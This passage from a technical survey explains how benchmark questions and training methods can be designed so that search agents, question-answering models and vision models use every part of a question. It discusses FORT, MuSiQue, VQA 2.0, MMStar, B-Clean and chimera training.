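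**The agent can search directly for a name, number or phrase in the question.** One long question about a Canadian union leader quoted his remark that people "want to work, not protest". An agent searched for the phrase and identified the leader, Jack Munro, in its second round of searching. To prevent this, FORT leaves out the names of intermediate people and places and makes exact values vaguer, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century".

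**The model can recall the answer without searching.** One question leads from a coastal town to a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and the death of a legendary queen. The model proposed Cleopatra before searching, as many people would. To make this less likely, FORT favors obscure subjects, especially ones without an English Wikipedia page.

These risks overlap. The question about 1951 also mentions a founding convention on refugees, commonly called the 1951 Refugee Convention, so a model could easily answer that one from memory too.

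Memory may also inflate scores on established benchmarks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before its construction. No agent scored above 2% without search, and agents with search scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Memory probably explains part of this difference, but the new questions also avoid world-famous events, so the relevant pages may be harder to find.

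Finally, FORT runs a strong search agent on each draft question and rewrites the draft once if the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 searches. One draft asked for the director of a film released in the year the Soviet Union shot down a certain aircraft, which had come from an airport with four runways. The revision mentioned only "a certain country during the Cold War" and an international airport.

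Rewriting the drafts that had been too easy raised their average number of searches from 28.7 to 55.6. It may also have made a few questions less clear. Annotators judged 49 of 50 sampled questions unambiguous before the rewriting and 46 of 50 afterwards.

### Reading the search log

Because the minimum is unknown, Deng and colleagues measure three things in the logs of successful runs:

- the number of searches;
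- the round in which the correct answer first appears, either in the search results or in the model's own text;
- whether the model names the answer before any search result does.

A round is one turn of the agent and can include several searches.

A question can look demanding when judged by the number of searches an agent runs, even if the answer appears early. On 200 questions from OpenSeeker, an open dataset for training search agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 50.2 searches per successful run, but the answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average. In 20% of successful runs, the model named the answer before it appeared in any search result.

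An early appearance of the answer in the search results doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut. The answer may be one name in a long list, and the agent may have no reason yet to choose it. The agent may also use its remaining searches to confirm the other clues. Still, the measure shows that the number of searches is poor evidence of how hard the answer was to find.

The result also depends on the agent. When the researchers repeated the test with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, it needed 84.7 searches on OpenSeeker's questions and first encountered the answer at round 9.3. On FORT's questions, it needed 141.0 searches and first encountered the answer at round 46.9, the latest of the seven datasets tested.

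The third measure is fairly accurate. People who read the logs confirmed 89% of the cases it flagged and found the same behaviour in only 3% of those it didn't. But a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a dataset is good, because when a search quickly brings up the answer, the model has little time to guess it first. Qwen3.5-397B named the answer early in only 2.1% of runs on InfoSeek, where it needed just 20.6 searches, compared with 10.7% on FORT.

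### Does training on harder questions help?

Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer FORT questions, then trained smaller models to imitate 40,000 of its successful runs. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters improved from 62.9% to 83.3% on BrowseComp, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 84.4%. Imitating a strong model would probably help with almost any set of training questions, so this gain doesn't show how much the questions' resistance to shortcuts contributed.

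In a smaller but more informative experiment, the researchers trained the same base model on four sets of 3,000 runs, all produced by the same teacher. Three sets came from a pool of six open datasets, and the fourth came from FORT.

| Source of questions | Average searches per run | Round when the answer first appears | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7% |
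| Open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7% |
| Open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9% |

With the number of searches equal, FORT's advantage was 3.2 points, far smaller than the 20-point gain from the full training. This is the best available estimate of what its questions add beyond the effect of longer searches. Some of the advantage may come from differences in the questions' subjects and sources rather than from resisting shortcuts, and some could be chance, because each score comes from a single run of the benchmark.

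Removing six of FORT's controls in stages lowered a smaller model's BrowseComp score from 61.9% to 54.9% and its average number of searches from 92.3 to 30.7. Among the open datasets, a similar drop in searches came with a 5-point loss, so fewer searches could explain much of the 7-point drop here.

Models trained on FORT also beat three other search agents built on the same base models by 6.8 to 19.8 points. Most competing developers don't fully disclose what data they trained on or how much, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the questions.

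### Extra clues that taught a bad habit

Extra clues can make training worse if they are too informative. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search a fictional world of 1,000 people, each with a short article. A program generated the people, their relationships, the articles and the questions. Training rewarded only the final answer.

The basic questions were chains of up to seven hops, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" A second version of the training added up to three conditions about people in the chain, such as their hobby, occupation or date of birth. Half of its questions had two or three conditions.

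The extra conditions made many questions easier, though they should have given the agent more to check. The search tool returned the three articles most similar to the query, so pasting in a whole question that contained a rare date of birth often brought up the right person's article before the agent had found Alice's parent. In FORT's terms, the date was both a clue that was nearly enough by itself to identify the person and a value the agent could search for directly.

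The habit carried over to real questions, where it worked badly. One question was which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The agent trained with extra conditions searched for the entire question, tried five close variations of it, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by Julian Lennon, who performed "Valotte". The agent trained on plain chains first searched for who performed "Valotte", then for the song McCartney wrote for Lennon, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

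Kabra and colleagues report that the first agent began with the whole question in the vast majority of its runs on real questions, and scored lower on them. Part of the loss could have come from training on fewer plain chains. But a third version, which had half of its plain chains replaced with comparisons, such as which of two people is older, did better on real comparison questions than either of the others, so what replaced the chains mattered.

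The evidence is limited to two models with about 3 billion parameters. One of the two training runs for Llama-3.2-3B with extra conditions became unstable, so the researchers used an earlier version of that model, which may have lowered its score. They didn't test vaguer conditions, such as a decade of birth instead of a date, which FORT's results suggest could help.

Fictional worlds do have an advantage for the fourth risk, answering from memory. Kabra and colleagues tested this with two matching sets of questions, one about real entities and the other with invented names. Qwen2.5-3B originally scored about 8 points higher on the real names. Training on real Wikipedia questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training on fictional chains closed it. The fictional training didn't help Phi-4-mini, whose gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

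### Which clues lead to the answer

An agent can search for a clue and then not use what it finds. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this by turning each search log into a graph. Each search is a point, with an arrow to any later search its results contributed to, or to the answer if they contributed to that. A language model identifies most of these connections, and its graphs agreed well with 100 made by people (average F1 of 86%).

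The researchers analysed 1,350 runs by five agents and found that the share of clues an agent used to reach its answer is much better evidence that the answer is correct than the share it searched for at any point. They don't report an average share of clues checked. For each measure, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct run has a higher share than a randomly chosen incorrect run by the same agent. A measure with no predictive value would score 0.5.

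| Benchmark | Clues used in any search | Clues used in searches that led to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.459 | 0.764 |
| WebWalker-Hard | 0.568 | 0.680 |

For BrowseComp, where one clue often depends on another, the second column counts only clues on the longest chain of searches leading to the answer. For WebWalker-Hard, where an agent can check the clues independently, it counts clues in searches that directly supported the answer. In one failed run with independent clues, those searches covered only half the clues.

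These figures don't establish that skipping clues causes mistakes. An agent that has found the right person can easily connect the remaining clues to that person, so finding the answer may lead it to use more clues. The measure also counts a clue as used if its words appear in a search, whether or not the results confirm it. An agent that pasted in a whole question could therefore get a full score on WebWalker-Hard, as long as that search supported its answer. Another agent settled on Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic, found facts that contradicted the question, and carried on, but its run still scored highly.

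Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, measure confirmation more directly. For each candidate and each clue, a language model records whether the search results support the clue, contradict it or leave it open. It also records whether the agent's written reasoning treats the clue as met. An answer is "underverified" if the results don't support every clue, even if the answer is right. The researchers describe four ways this happens:

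- The agent states that a clue is met without any evidence.
- It overlooks evidence that a clue is not met.
- It repeats similar searches without learning anything new, then gives up and answers.
- It answers without ever addressing one of the clues.

They then gave agents a running list of which clues the results had confirmed. This reduced underverified answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. The improvement suggests that leaving clues unchecked causes some wrong answers, and an intervention is better evidence of this than a correlation. But making the list also involves splitting the question into clues and comparing the results with each one, which the agent would otherwise have to do itself, so a simple reminder to check everything might help less.

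### When skipping a clue is reasonable

Ko and colleagues count any unconfirmed clue as a failure, whereas Deng and colleagues let their ideal solver stop once it has confirmed enough clues to identify the answer. In the earlier question about Marie Curie, an agent that confirms only her Nobel Prizes in two sciences has underverified its answer by the stricter standard, even though those prizes are enough to identify her and checking the other clues would waste time.

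An agent often can't tell whether the clues it has confirmed are enough to identify the answer. A page naming someone who wrote a concerto for tuba and glass harmonica doesn't establish that nobody else wrote one. Checking another clue can guard against this mistake with little extra work, and the rarest remaining clue is usually the best one to check.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of its candidate. The right composer certainly studied law, while a wrong one has about a 3% chance of having done so, going by the 150 in 5,000. If the agent confirms the law degree, the probability that it has the right composer rises to

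0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.03) = 99.3%.

Confirming a conservatory post, which 28% of the composers held, would raise the probability that the candidate is correct only to 93.5%. Once the agent has confirmed the law degree, also confirming the conservatory post adds about half a percentage point, so skipping that check is reasonable unless a mistake would have serious consequences. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent and the sources reliable.

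If the question is accurate and the source is right, a candidate answer that contradicts one clue is wrong however many others it fits, so a search agent can't safely ignore the contradiction.

Skipping a clue is also an error when the question doesn't guarantee a single answer. Benchmark questions usually guarantee one, but someone looking for a hotel near the station with step-free access for under £100 may have several suitable choices or none. Even if only one hotel is near the station, it may lack step-free access or cost too much. The person needs all three conditions met, so the agent has to check each one.

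## Writing and filtering questions so that every part is needed

To get questions that need every part, benchmark makers can build them from simpler questions, add items until a shortcut stops working, or delete items that a solver can answer with a part missing. The FORT search questions are an example of the first method. All three methods leave some shortcuts behind, and deleting items can also distort the scores.

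### Joining single-hop questions

The longer a chain of facts is, the more a model can gain from a shortcut. A model that gets each hop right 90% of the time gets all four hops of a chain right about 66% of the time, so it would score higher with a shortcut that jumps to the last hop and works 70% of the time. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *MuSiQue* and then built about 25,000 questions in which jumping ahead should fail. Their eight-step procedure starts with single-hop questions, each paired with a paragraph containing its answer, from five existing datasets.

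1. Discard questions that are probably faulty, such as those that none of five trained models can answer even partly.
2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
3. Keep a pair only if the second question depends on the first. Hide the name in the second question and give trained models the right paragraph among nine distractors. If they can still find the answer, drop the pair. Also drop it if they can answer the first question without any paragraph.
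4. Join the remaining pairs into questions of two to four hops.
5. Make sure that the training questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions.
6. Give each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors resemble the question's wording, and they all come from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions, so their style doesn't give them away.
7. Have crowd workers write each chain as one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
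8. Make an unanswerable copy of each question by choosing one hop and supplying only paragraphs that don't contain its answer.

Only 26.5% of the second questions passed step 3. Even so, when the researchers repeated the check with models trained on the finished dataset, about a fifth of the second questions in the validation set failed it.

The table gives the F1 scores of two kinds of solver on MuSiQue and two earlier datasets. The first reads a single paragraph. The second takes the test for disconnected reasoning, which never gives a model all the facts at once.

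| Solver | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Part of this drop occurred because MuSiQue is harder for every model. The type of model used for the disconnected scores had an ordinary score of 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. It could have earned about 80% of its points on each dataset without connecting the facts. MuSiQue greatly reduced the number of points the model could earn this way, but not their share of its ordinary score.

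The researchers also rebuilt the dataset without some of the steps. Without step 3, the check for connected hops, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. With a random split in place of step 5, it scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. The split therefore mattered more than the check, although it doesn't test whether hops are connected. Someone who writes careful questions and then divides them at random into training and test sets can lose most of the benefit.

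The unanswerable copies made the test even stricter. A model gets credit only if it gives the right answer and correctly judges which version is answerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best ordinary model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The labels aren't perfect. One of the researchers checked 50 items and agreed with the label on 45.

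### Where current models stand on MuSiQue

In 2021 the best model scored 28.1 F1 on the four-hop questions. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) reports 50.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a standard agent method and 62.2 with the paper's own method. *Toryx Stratum* (2026) tested eleven models on the full range of questions in October 2026. The five best were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1, Grok 4.6, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other six gave exactly the reference answer 31.3% to 49.7% of the time. This scoring understates what the models can do because it required an exact match and counted empty or cut-off replies as wrong.

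The three current models that Tao and colleagues tested did well on MuSiQue, but deleting one hop's evidence usually left their correct answers unchanged, which suggests that the dataset now protects less well against shortcuts. Step 3 used Longformer, a language model from 2020 that could answer far fewer questions from memory than current models can. That step also checked for answers from memory only on the first question of each pair.

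*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that models rely on the documents and not on memory, because accuracy on MuSiQue fell almost to zero without any documents. But most of the models replied "Unanswerable", and they might still have recalled the answer if pressed, or if only one document had been missing.

### Two images for every question

Balancing keeps the existing questions and adds new items that make the shortcut fail. The best-known example is version 2.0 of the Visual Question Answering dataset (VQA). In the first version, the answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is" was "tennis". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the image and tended to ask about things in it.

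Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for a second image for every question. A crowd worker saw the question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and had to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question about the new image. The finished dataset has about 1.1 million pairs of an image and a question, almost twice as many as the original dataset.

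The answer to each question has to vary from image to image, so that a solver needs the image to answer correctly. Making all answers equally common across the dataset wouldn't have been enough, because a solver could still guess from the wording of the question. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, while for "Is the man standing" it was "no" 69% of the time.

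A model that saw only the question scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the old data, and 43.0% when trained and tested on the new. The winner of a 2016 competition, which also saw the image, fell from 60.4% to 59.1%. The advantage of having the image grew from about 12 points to 16. Another model, trained on the old data, gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training on the new data reduced this to 49.4%, which is still about half the pairs.

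Workers couldn't find a suitable second image for 22% of the questions. One of these asked for the colour of a banana, and none of the similar photographs showed a banana that wasn't yellow. Searching for natural images fails where the usual answer is most reliable, which is also where a second image would be most useful. Editing the photograph, as Xie and Alanwar did to make bananas purple, can supply some of the missing images. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the second image workers chose was the same as for the original.

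### How many objects to add

The red-and-round example shows that balancing can require many more objects. Suppose that 300 of the 475 objects that aren't red are round. A solver that ignores shape can't distinguish the red, round objects from the 25 red objects of other shapes, and a solver that ignores colour can't distinguish them from the 300 round objects of other colours. Shape matters as much as colour when these two groups of "no" objects are the same size, so balancing them requires adding 275 red objects that aren't round.

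| | Original data | Shape matters as much as colour | Neither part predicts "yes" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Red, not round | 25 | 300 | 500 |
| Round, not red | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Neither | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 97.5% | 76.5% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 70.0% | 76.5% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy from always answering "no" | 50.0% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
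| Loss added by ignoring shape (bits per item) | 0.145 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Loss added by ignoring colour (bits per item) | 0.764 | 0.599 | 0.597 |

Adding 275 objects makes the two parts equally important, but either one alone still gives 76.5% accuracy, compared with 60.8% from always answering "no". Removing that advantage requires 675 new objects, which give every red, round object one counterpart that differs in shape and one that differs in colour. This is the same idea as giving each question a second image.

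In the last column, however, the answer to 70% of the items is "no", and adding more red, round objects to balance the answers would make colour and shape predictive again. When a question requires two conditions, a tester cannot balance the answers and both conditions at once. A tester who uses such data should report paired accuracy, because a solver that always answers "no" gets none of the pairs right.

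### Deleting what a text-only model can answer

Filtering takes the least work of the three methods because it needs no new questions. The benchmark maker runs a partial-input test and deletes the questions that solvers answer correctly.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark built by filtering out questions that models could answer without the image. Eight text-only models attempted 22,401 questions from six image benchmarks. Some questions contained their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The researchers deleted every question that three or more of the models got right, which removed 48%. Three experts then helped choose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. On these, 22 text-only models scored between 7% and 26%. Guessing would score about 25%, and many of the lowest scores were probably below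 that because the models refused to answer.

Some of the deleted questions were probably sound. If eight models guess independently among four options, three or more will be right on 32% of questions.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a rule that is much less sensitive to luck. Four text-only models tried each question in the MMMU benchmark ten times, and the researchers deleted a question only if at least three models got it right more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts then increased the options from four to as many as ten and rejected 70 questions, leaving 1,730. The researchers also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot, so a model has to read it from the image.

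Scores on the new benchmark, averaged over both formats, were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU. The filter caused only a small part of this drop. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, 54.0% with the extra options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The extra options reduce the benefit of guessing, but they can also mislead a model that does use the image, because they add plausible wrong answers. They hardly changed the ranking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped the top two places, and no model moved more than two places.

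The filter didn't last, since leading models of late 2025 could answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without images.

### Filtering for the models under test

*MIRAGE*, published in March 2026, proposes a filter called B-Clean that uses the models being compared. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester deletes every question that any model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table gives accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

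| Benchmark | Questions removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The paper reports that cleaning changed the rankings on two of the three benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. After cleaning, the two models that swapped were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so chance could easily have decided their order. The change in their gap on MMMU-Pro is more informative, since GPT-5.1 was eight points ahead before cleaning.

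Luck also affects B-Clean far more than the older filters. Three models guessing independently would eliminate 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions even if the text contained no clues to the answers, and each additional model would remove more. The paper acknowledges that the cleaned scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

The low scores on MicroVQA should be read carefully for the same reason. B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that gave the same answers with the image would therefore score zero on them, not the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter also keeps questions with a wrong answer key, because models rarely match a wrong key. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were faulty, and the filter kept all of them but only a quarter of the questions overall, they would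 make up 20% of those left.

Asking each question several times, as Yue and colleagues did, would reduce the number of sound questions discarded because a model guessed correctly. It would also help to delete as many questions at random as the filter removes and measure how much the scores change.

### Training a solver on the test questions

A filter removes only the questions that its chosen solvers can already answer by a shortcut. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that a solver could learn. They divided a benchmark's questions into five groups, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They did this five times, testing on a different group each time, so that every question got a score from a model that hadn't trained on it. For VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130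 questions about videos, the procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, the solver scored about equally low on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so a filter based on it would have rated them equally safe. Training raised the solver's score on the VSI-Bench questions by 13.6 points, more than twice the gain on MMStar. The patterns it could learn were often simple. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object 60 times out of 64.

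A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test answers. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions written with VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the 20.4-point gain is weak evidence that the model learned to use the video better.

A solver trained on the test questions can miss shortcuts that rely on outside knowledge. It learned almost no shortcuts from MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o was probably using knowledge from its earlier training, which the smaller solver lacked and couldn't get from a few hundred questions. A benchmark maker therefore needs to test with both a strong existing model and a solver trained on the benchmark. When the questions are split for training and testing, those about the same video should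 stay together, or the solver may score well by remembering facts about that video.

Brown and colleagues then used the patterns to write filters by hand, which removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. This control makes the result more convincing than B-Clean's, although the gap widened substantially for only two of the models tested. An automatic filter widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

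The filtering also changed what the benchmark measures, because it removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate benchmark, not a replacement.

### Should one feature ever predict the answer?

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly to balance datasets. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should give any information about the answer. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negative review. If the word predicts the label, a model can score well by counting words without learning how they combine.

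They also show why such correlations are so common. Suppose a word should be equally common in positive and negative examples, but writers who think of a negative example containing it discard the example with probability *r* and try again. The share of positive examples among those containing the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), or two thirds if *r* is 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same writers doesn't reduce this share. It only makes the bias easier to detect, using the statistic

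z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where *n* is the number of times the feature occurs, *p* is how often it comes with a given label and *p*₀ is how often it would do so if it gave no information. For redness in the original 1,000 objects, *z* is about 21, while chance alone seldom produces a value above 3. In SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, the test flagged many ordinary words, including "for" and "to".

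Editing examples can remove these correlations, but the edits need to be balanced. Gardner and colleagues recommend that about half of the edits involving any given word change the answer. Editing removed most of the correlations in a set of yes-or-no questions where typically 43% of such edits changed the answer. It made no visible difference to the correlations in a set of film reviews where every edit changed the label.

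Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that full balance cannot be achieved. In a training set of four phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word appears once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the four word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs too would mean giving each phrase both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and still leave enough to learn from.

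The red-and-round question supports their point. The answer is always "no" for an object that isn't red, so colour must give some information about the answer however many objects anyone adds. But answering the question still requires both parts. Gardner and colleagues' condition is therefore too strict as a definition of a good compound question, though their test is still useful for finding words that predict the answer for no good reason.

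Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing would remove useful knowledge. For example, a model should be able to infer that someone who receives a gift is usually happy about it, even when the text doesn't say so. This objection is much stronger for training data than for tests. Training on equal numbers of yellow and purple bananas might weaken a model's association between bananas and yellow, but testing it on purple ones doesn't change what it has learned. A benchmark maker can therefore balance a test closely without deciding how balanced the training data should be.

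Their remaining objection is that filtering leads to an arms race. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a filtered benchmark, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two, and they argue that larger models keep finding subtler correlations. But accuracy would also rise if models had become better at the task, so the rise alone can't show which happened. Retraining a text-only solver or repeating the swap test with each new generation of models would help distinguish the two explanations.

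## Changing the training so that the model uses every part

When a test shows that a model ignores part of the question, a developer can change the training examples, the loss, or both. The developer can instead leave the model unchanged and check or adjust its output at run time.

### The same scene with a new instruction

The most direct remedy is to train on more separating items. For robots this takes a lot of work, because someone normally has to record the right movement for each item. *Same Scene, Different Task* describes a method called CRAFT that reuses existing recordings instead.

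The paper's simulated task has cubes and plates in the same four colours. The recordings cover only the four matching combinations, such as putting the blue cube on the blue plate. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, the image is enough to predict the plate. After standard fine-tuning, three policies succeeded in at least 98.8% of trials on the matching combinations but only 1.1% to 8.4% on the other twelve. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, a real robot picked up the blue cube but put it on the blue plate.

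CRAFT takes an image from a recording and changes the instruction to a combination that nobody recorded. For example, the image might show the robot reaching for the blue cube while the new instruction asks for the yellow one.

1. The model forms two internal representations. One uses the image and the new instruction to represent the skill needed now, picking up the yellow cube. The other represents the scene and uses only the image.
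2. CRAFT finds a recording in which the robot does pick up the yellow cube.
3. It combines the skill representation from the altered example with the scene representation from that recording, and trains the model to predict that recording's movement.

Other altered examples change only a later step, such as which plate to use, while the robot is still reaching for the cube. In these examples, the robot's movement should stay the same.

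CRAFT raised success on the unrecorded combinations to between 64.3% and 84.2%, while success on the recorded ones stayed at 94.0% or higher. On the real robot, success on unrecorded combinations rose from 9 to 43 of 60 trials. Both kinds of altered example were necessary. On the unrecorded combinations, π0.5 succeeded 14.7% of the time with only the examples that change the current skill, 0.4% with only those that don't, and 84.2% with both.

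The method needs a fixed order of steps and a recording of every skill, and it uses a vision-language model to label the skill shown at each moment. It was less successful on tasks with a third step, where its success rate on unrecorded combinations was 31.9% to 62.6%.

### Recombining parts of different examples

If a rule determines the answer, a program can make separating items by mixing parts of existing examples. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train networks to detect images and videos that break a given rule in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*. If the training data contains no violations, a network that always reports "no violation" makes no mistakes on it.

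Their method, chimera training, is easy to follow with the red-and-round question. The network has one input for judging colour and another for judging shape, and both normally receive features of the same image. Chimera training shuffles the examples with a permutation π that leaves none in its original place. The colour input then receives the features of example *i*, and the shape input those of example π(*i*). The new answer is

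(is example *i* red?) AND (is example π(*i*) round?).

With a red ball, a green cube and a blue ball, one permutation gives these items.

| Colour input | Shape input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | Green cube | No |
| Green cube | Blue ball | No |
| Blue ball | Red ball | No |

The first row is a separating item for shape, and none of the three original objects was one. If 300 of the 475 objects that aren't red are round, about 105 of every 1,000 shuffled items would be red but not round, compared with 25 originally. Shuffling would produce such items even if the original data had none.

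Ascárate and colleagues measured how often a network gave a random violation a higher anomaly score than a random normal example. Networks trained without shuffling scored 0.500 on all three datasets, the same as guessing, which is unsurprising because their training included no violations. Networks trained with shuffling scored between 0.724 and 0.899. Chimera training also beat a harder comparison method on every dataset. That method multiplies the probabilities of the separate concepts as if they were independent, and it scored between 0.490 and 0.821. A simpler network trained on shuffled data did almost as well as the full design, so most of the benefit came from the shuffled examples.

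The method only works if every training image has a label for each concept in the rule. It also can't handle most questions about photographs, because no rule gives the right answer when a program pairs "What colour is the banana?" with a random picture.

### Full and shortened chains

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built image questions for this training in which each hop depends on earlier ones and the final answer is a number. They kept a question only if four annotators independently reached the same answer, and dropped it if a weaker model got it right in all eight attempts.

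Adding these questions to the usual training data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for each of two models. To test whether the chains mattered, the researchers also trained the smaller model on shortened chains. Its average score over five benchmarks was 70.4 with full chains, 66.7 with only the second half of each chain and 64.3 with only the last hop.

Wang and colleagues conclude that preserving the long dependencies is important. But the same model without any chained questions averages 68.5 on those benchmarks. The full chains therefore added about two points, and the shortened ones apparently lowered the average, possibly because a last hop such as "multiply this total by the number of toy figures" makes little sense without the earlier ones. The benchmarks also measure only accuracy, so the gain doesn't show that the model became less likely to skip hops.

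### Training beside a partial model

A developer who can't change the examples can change the loss, so that the model gains little from learning the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a deliberately limited model, such as one that sees only the type of question and not the image. They then trained the main model in combination with it. For each answer, the method multiplies the main model's probability *p* by the partial model's probability *b*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

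p̂ ∝ p × b.

The loss depends on the combined probability p̂, but training changes only the main model, which later answers alone.

In the red-and-round data, a colour-only model gives "yes" a probability of 95.2% for any red object. If the main model is still at 50%, the combined probability is also 95.2%. The loss on a red ball is therefore already low, and the main model gains nothing by learning the colour rule again. On a red cube the loss is high, and only learning about shape can lower it. If the main model gives "no" a probability of 99% for the cube, the combined probability of "no" rises from 4.8% to

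(0.99 × 0.048) / (0.99 × 0.048 + 0.01 × 0.952) = 83%.

This example also shows a danger for compound questions. The colour-only model gives "no" a probability of 1 for anything that isn't red, so the combined answer is right whatever the main model outputs, and the main model learns nothing from those 475 objects. It could reach the lowest possible loss by replacing the colour shortcut with a shape shortcut, and would then answer "yes" for a blue ball when used without the colour-only model. Clark and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem, that the main model in effect has less training data because it doesn't need to solve items that the partial model handles well.

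They also had the main model set how much weight the partial model gets on each item. They tested both versions on VQA-CP, a set of image questions whose usual answers differ between training and test. For questions beginning "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the plain product and 48.7% with the adjustable weight. Adding a penalty that keeps the weight from falling to zero raised accuracy to 52.1%, but they chose its strength using the test set.

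These methods usually reduce performance on ordinary data. Adding the penalty raised F1 from 42.5 to 51.8 on a reading test with misleading sentences added, but lowered it from 80.6 to 75.9 on the ordinary test.

### Better scores without better use of the image

A higher score on VQA-CP is weak evidence that a model uses the image more. The usual answers change between training and test, so a model can also score higher by relying less on the answers that were common in training.

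*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) showed that this had happened with two well-known remedies, HINT and SCR. Both train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question. The researchers repeated the training with irrelevant regions and then with random ones.

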